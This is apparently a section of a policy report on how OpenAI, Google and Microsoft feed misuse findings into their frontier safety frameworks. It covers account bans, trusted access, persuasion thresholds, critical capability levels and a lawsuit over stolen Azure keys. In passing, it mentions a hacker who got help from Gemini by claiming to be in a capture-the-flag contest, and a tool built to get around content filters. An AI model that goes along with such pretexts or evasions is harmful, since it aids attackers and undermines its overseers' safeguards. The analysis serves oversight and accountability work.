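OpenAI also monitors accounts over time. An account that sets off the monitors often enough can get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then apply a stricter version of the model's refusal rules, limit access to its hacking or biology abilities, or ban the user. Tracking accounts this way suits the "gray zone" of requests that look innocent one at a time. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each customer, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the company's other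 customers. These identifiers are optional, and a reseller that hides its customers has a strong incentive not to use them.

Verified security professionals can apply for a form of trusted access called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra normally completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. The restriction therefore has a large effect, and a thief would gain a lot by stealing a verified user's login. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security, a sensible precaution given the trade in stolen credentials. Even with trusted access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests.

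All of these figures come from tests. OpenAI's framework suggests measuring how safeguards perform in the field, but the system card doesn't report how many accounts OpenAI banned for hacking, how long those accounts had been active, or how many banned users came back. Astra was too new to have a record of its own, but OpenAI had been releasing models it treated as High in cybersecurity since February, with similar layers of protection, and could have published seven months of results from those.

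### Persuasion outside the framework

The first version of the Preparedness Framework also tracked persuasion. Its Critical threshold, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change under the headline that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

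OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It also pointed out that it already investigated influence operations and banned the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI did not explain which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. The influence operations in its threat reports give some support to the decision not to track persuasion, since most reached few people and used methods older than AI. But they provide little evidence about whether a model meets the old Critical threshold, because even an extraordinarily persuasive model could get no readers through a fake account with no followers.

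The weaker part of OpenAI's decision was dropping persuasion completely. The framework has a second list, called Research Categories, for abilities that don't meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there. Doing the same for persuasion would have committed OpenAI to developing a threat model and ways to measure the danger. thezvi found OpenAI's argument unconvincing, and noted that output from OpenAI's own o3 model had included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category. The recommendation was good, though a model's output is weak evidence about whether its developer's policy is sound.

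OpenAI links to a threat report in its Preparedness Framework only where it explains why it removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. It presents its investigations of misuse as part of how it will address that risk instead. Propaganda cases have thus replaced a formal assessment of persuasion, though they could have been used as evidence in one.

The EU code then forced a partial return, because it requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes influence operations and election interference in that category, but calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is better than testing models beforehand. That is reasonable, since the success of propaganda depends heavily on who distributes it. But it means OpenAI relies mainly on usage rules and account bans. Without risk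 tiers, even the case of the Russian research center that OpenAI put in Category Five could not change a risk rating.

OpenAI could fix this without a test of persuasiveness. It already rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, so it could promise a formal reassessment whenever it finds, say, three operations in Category Four or above within a year.

### Old methods and high ratings

In October 2025 OpenAI concluded that hackers were not getting novel offensive capabilities from its models. Four months later it released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and by September 2026 it had a Critical one. These statements are compatible, and the reasons why help in interpreting both threat reports and system cards.

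The High threshold covers models that let people carry out familiar attacks on a much larger scale, and only the Critical threshold concerns new kinds of attack. CyberScoop wrote that the October report showed governments and criminals using AI to make their hacking more efficient or to expand it. Greater scale is the danger that the High threshold describes, though OpenAI found the report's findings reassuring because the methods were old.

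Investigators also judge what people obtained from a model with its safeguards on, while OpenAI rates versions of its models that hardly ever refuse. The hackers in the October report were using models that OpenAI had not yet placed at High. Their modest results therefore can't show what Astra would do for someone who got past its safeguards. Astra's success against a browser also doesn't show that any criminal has managed the same with it.

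If laboratory tests show that a model could do great damage, but attackers get little from it in practice, OpenAI could cite the difference as evidence that its safeguards may be working. To judge that, readers would need to know what attackers attempted and how often the safeguards stopped them.

OpenAI's threat reports haven't supplied that information for its most capable models, because the 2026 reports dealt mostly with influence operations and scams. The company's last general conclusion about hackers therefore predates every model it has treated as High or Critical in hacking.

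## Google's and Microsoft's risk frameworks

Google builds Gemini, hosts it, and investigates break-ins at other organizations, so it could connect misuse findings to its risk ratings without asking another company for data. Microsoft often investigates the misuse of models that other companies built. Both companies pass the first of the four steps because they act against the attackers they find. Google's safety framework allows, but does not require, the company to consider past misuse when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

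### What Google says it changed

Google (2025) wrote in its November threat report that it used intelligence about attackers to "strengthen both our classifiers and model". Google (2026) wrote something similar in February about its security controls and Gemini models. According to the trade publication TechInformed, Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, used the investigators' observations to harden the models and classifiers.

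These statements identify the kind of safeguard that changed but no particular classifier, date or test result. Google was more specific about the hacker who got help from Gemini by claiming to be in a capture-the-flag contest, because it linked its improvements to that trick. That case passes the second step, though Google published no test of the fix. Anthropic at least named the subjects its new classifiers cover.

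TechInformed reports that Google also took action against people who abused Gemini's sharing features and against services that sold "custom AI" but relied on other companies' models. Changes to Gemini do little against attackers who use something else. Google concedes that it cannot directly stop them from developing their own AI tools, so it monitors the underground market for such tools and tries to disrupt the attackers' operations.

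### Google's thresholds for hacking and manipulation

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks from the company's most capable models. Version 3.1, which appears to be the latest, dates from April 17, 2026. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The three CCLs for misuse concern hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

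A model reaches Google's critical capability level (CCL) for hacking if it helps attackers enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the CCL even if attackers could get the same help from a rival chatbot. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't put a number on "severe", so outsiders can't tell how close the attacks in Google's own threat reports come to the CCL.

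The manipulation level, which Google calls exploratory, applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations. The change must happen during interactions with the model. This seems to exclude most of the propaganda that AI companies have reported, because someone who reads a fake news article isn't interacting with the model that wrote it. The deceptive dating apps come closer, since the victims chatted with Claude directly, but Google may not regard paying for in-app coins as high-stakes.

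In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It set one for weapons of mass destruction and another for models that might evade human control, but none for hacking. This gap is odd because Google's threat investigators know most about hacking. A tracked level would let Google acknowledge that attackers were getting significant help from Gemini without having to show that the harm was severe. The company says it may add tracked levels for other risks.

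### Early warnings

Google normally assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to flag models that might reach the CCL before the next assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google analyzes how close it is to the CCL and prepares a response plan.

Most response plans focus on safeguards, but Google may change the alert threshold instead if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This is reasonable when a test has become too easy to be informative. Google should explain each change publicly, because otherwise it could keep changing the threshold as its models improved.

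According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' policies, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that the model, released in February 2026, crossed the alert threshold for hacking but did not reach the CCL. The same month, Google's investigators reported that state hackers had not achieved breakthrough capabilities with AI.

Google requires a safety case only for models that reach a critical capability level (CCL). It considers a model below all its thresholds acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is an inability claim. Google therefore did not need a safety case on hacking for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so there was no required safety case that its investigators' findings could have changed. One well-documented case in which Gemini made a severe attack possible would contradict the inability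 claim, but many cases of Gemini helping with phishing probably would not.

Google repeats the full assessment for a new version of a model if the model has become significantly more capable. It does not list the discovery of serious misuse as a reason to repeat the assessment.

### How misuse evidence could count

Google's framework has several places where findings from real misuse could matter.

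| Stage | Evidence Google may consider | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Tests, expert assessments and "other sources of information" | Whether a model gets closer scrutiny |
| Assessment of remaining risk | How often related events have happened and how severe they were | How strong the safeguards must be |
| After release | Monitoring of the model in use, including incidents | The safeguards, risk assessment or safety case |
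| Yearly review of the framework | Research, test results and information shared within the industry | The risks and thresholds themselves |

The second row is the most useful for misuse investigators. Google says its assessment could consider whether data suggest that attempted misuse is likely, in which case its safeguards would need to be stronger. If misuse seems unlikely, they "would not have to be so strong". A company that applied this rule to its threat reports would be using them as evidence in a risk decision, as the third step requires.

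If Google relaxed a safeguard because it had seen few attempts, it would also need to show that it was good at finding them.

Google may also consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker protections, the framework treats releasing Gemini as less likely to add much risk. Google's own investigation found that the criminals behind the zero-day exploit reported in May had probably used a model other than Gemini. Perversely, that finding could make hacking look more dangerous overall while making Gemini's contribution look smaller.

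After release, Google "may" update a safety case in response to incidents, and an internal body reviews material updates. The company does not say how serious an incident must be to prompt an update, or promise to publish the result. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, considers the framework improved overall but calls the new governance section thin and criticizes Google for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. This matters here because Google can choose whether to use much of the evidence from misuse.

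Google does not name its Threat Intelligence Group in the framework and mentions threat hunting only as a way to protect model weights from theft. The group's investigators may still contribute to risk assessments, since Google DeepMind evidently used their findings to improve safeguards. But readers can't tell from the framework alone whether those findings also reach the people who decide on ratings.

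### The reports on Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google DeepMind publishes full test results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) based its threat modeling for weapons of mass destruction on case studies, published research and expert advice. Google acknowledged that its estimates of harm were uncertain because there was little historical data. There is much more historical data on hacking, so case studies should be even more useful there.

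Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses hacking, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction separately. For each, Google describes threat models, tests the model against the CCL and reports on outside testing. Another chapter covers how well safeguards recognize dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks. Google gives less than a page to monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and about 11 pages to assessing Argon against the manipulation CCL.

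No heading in the chapters on mitigations, misuse risks and safeguards mentions the Threat Intelligence Group or a real case of misuse. This is only weak evidence that Google left out its investigators' findings, because it could use them in the threat models or safeguard tests without giving them their own section. The headings do show that Google organized the assessment around tests, as OpenAI did for Astra.

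Google first offered Argon only to a select group of trusted cyber defenders, through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). According to Google, Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The ability to find such flaws would also be valuable to extortionists, which is a good reason to give defenders access first.

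Under the framework, a small or private release can count as less risky than a public one. The restriction would pass the fourth step if Google had cited a finding about real attackers as a reason for it. Google's investigators had published a report on increasingly autonomous attacks weeks earlier, but the timing doesn't show that the report influenced the restriction.

### Microsoft's framework

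Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025. OpenAI has a newer document with the same title. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, includes Microsoft among 12 developers with published safety policies.

In that version, Microsoft tracks three abilities: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, which includes doing AI research. It first uses general benchmarks to find models that may be at the frontier, then tests those models more deeply and rates each ability low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs further review and stronger protections before release, and Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

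The ratings also reflect how much help a model gives beyond what existing tools and openly available models provide. Microsoft's investigators could contribute to that judgment, since they see which tools attackers use and where AI saves them time. Microsoft lists abuse monitoring among its safeguards, along with ways for employees, customers and outsiders to report serious incidents.

Fraud and propaganda are not among the three tracked abilities. Microsoft's clearest example of everyday AI misuse, the North Korean workers it calls Jasper Sleet, therefore does not directly affect a rating, however many companies hire them. The workers could affect one indirectly if they used their jobs to prepare a destructive attack.

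### When another company built the model

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, so OpenAI, Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for preventing misuse. OpenAI trains a model, tests its dangerous abilities and makes the safety argument for it. Microsoft runs the service, controls customers' accounts and can add its own filters. The customer has to keep its API keys secret. A criminal who steals a key may exploit weaknesses at all three, so an incident can weaken Microsoft's claim that its safeguards work without showing that OpenAI's tests were wrong.

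Microsoft and OpenAI have had at least one formal way to combine their evidence. In a description of its safety policies for the UK's 2023 AI summit, Microsoft said the two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021. The board reviewed models above an agreed level of capability before release. Microsoft could have used the board to raise its investigators' findings, but it did not say in the description whether it had.

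Microsoft's findings can contribute more to another company's safety argument when Microsoft can identify the model the attackers used. In the 2024 disclosure, Microsoft recognized state hackers' infrastructure and OpenAI found their accounts, so OpenAI could compare the hackers' requests with its own tests. Microsoft and Anthropic both described the CaptiveCrunch attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic could similarly use the two descriptions to judge how long its safeguards failed and what damage followed.

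When Microsoft finds only stylistic traces of AI in malware, it usually can't identify the model, so the finding can't show that a particular company's safeguards failed. The finding can still help developers estimate how many people attempt an attack and decide what kinds of attackers to include in their threat models.

The EU code also covers incidents involving similar models, so Microsoft's findings could matter to developers whose models were not involved. But Microsoft would have to give those developers enough detail to compare the models, and its public reports often lack that detail.

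### The lawsuit over stolen access

In December 2024, Microsoft also sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had taken part in a scheme to sell access to its Azure OpenAI Service using API keys stolen from customers. The company said it had discovered the abuse in July 2024. Some of the defendants had allegedly built a program called de3u, which let people generate images with OpenAI's DALL-E model and was designed to get around Microsoft's content filters.

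The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 the company amended its complaint to name four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It called the network Storm-2139 and divided its members into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who, according to Microsoft, made sexual images of celebrities and others without their consent.

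By suing, Microsoft could do more than ban accounts. It could take over infrastructure outside its own service, look for evidence there and identify people who had hidden behind customers' accounts. Its claims were also easier to challenge than those in a typical threat report, because Microsoft had to present evidence to a judge and the defendants could dispute it. The claims remain allegations unless a court rules on them or the defendants admit them.

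Microsoft said it had revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards, so the case passes the first step and, less clearly, the second. Microsoft did not publish a test showing that a program like de3u would now fail. The images seriously harmed the people in them, but they fall outside the three abilities that Microsoft's framework tracks. The group's use of stolen keys is more relevant to those abilities, because hackers use stolen keys too.
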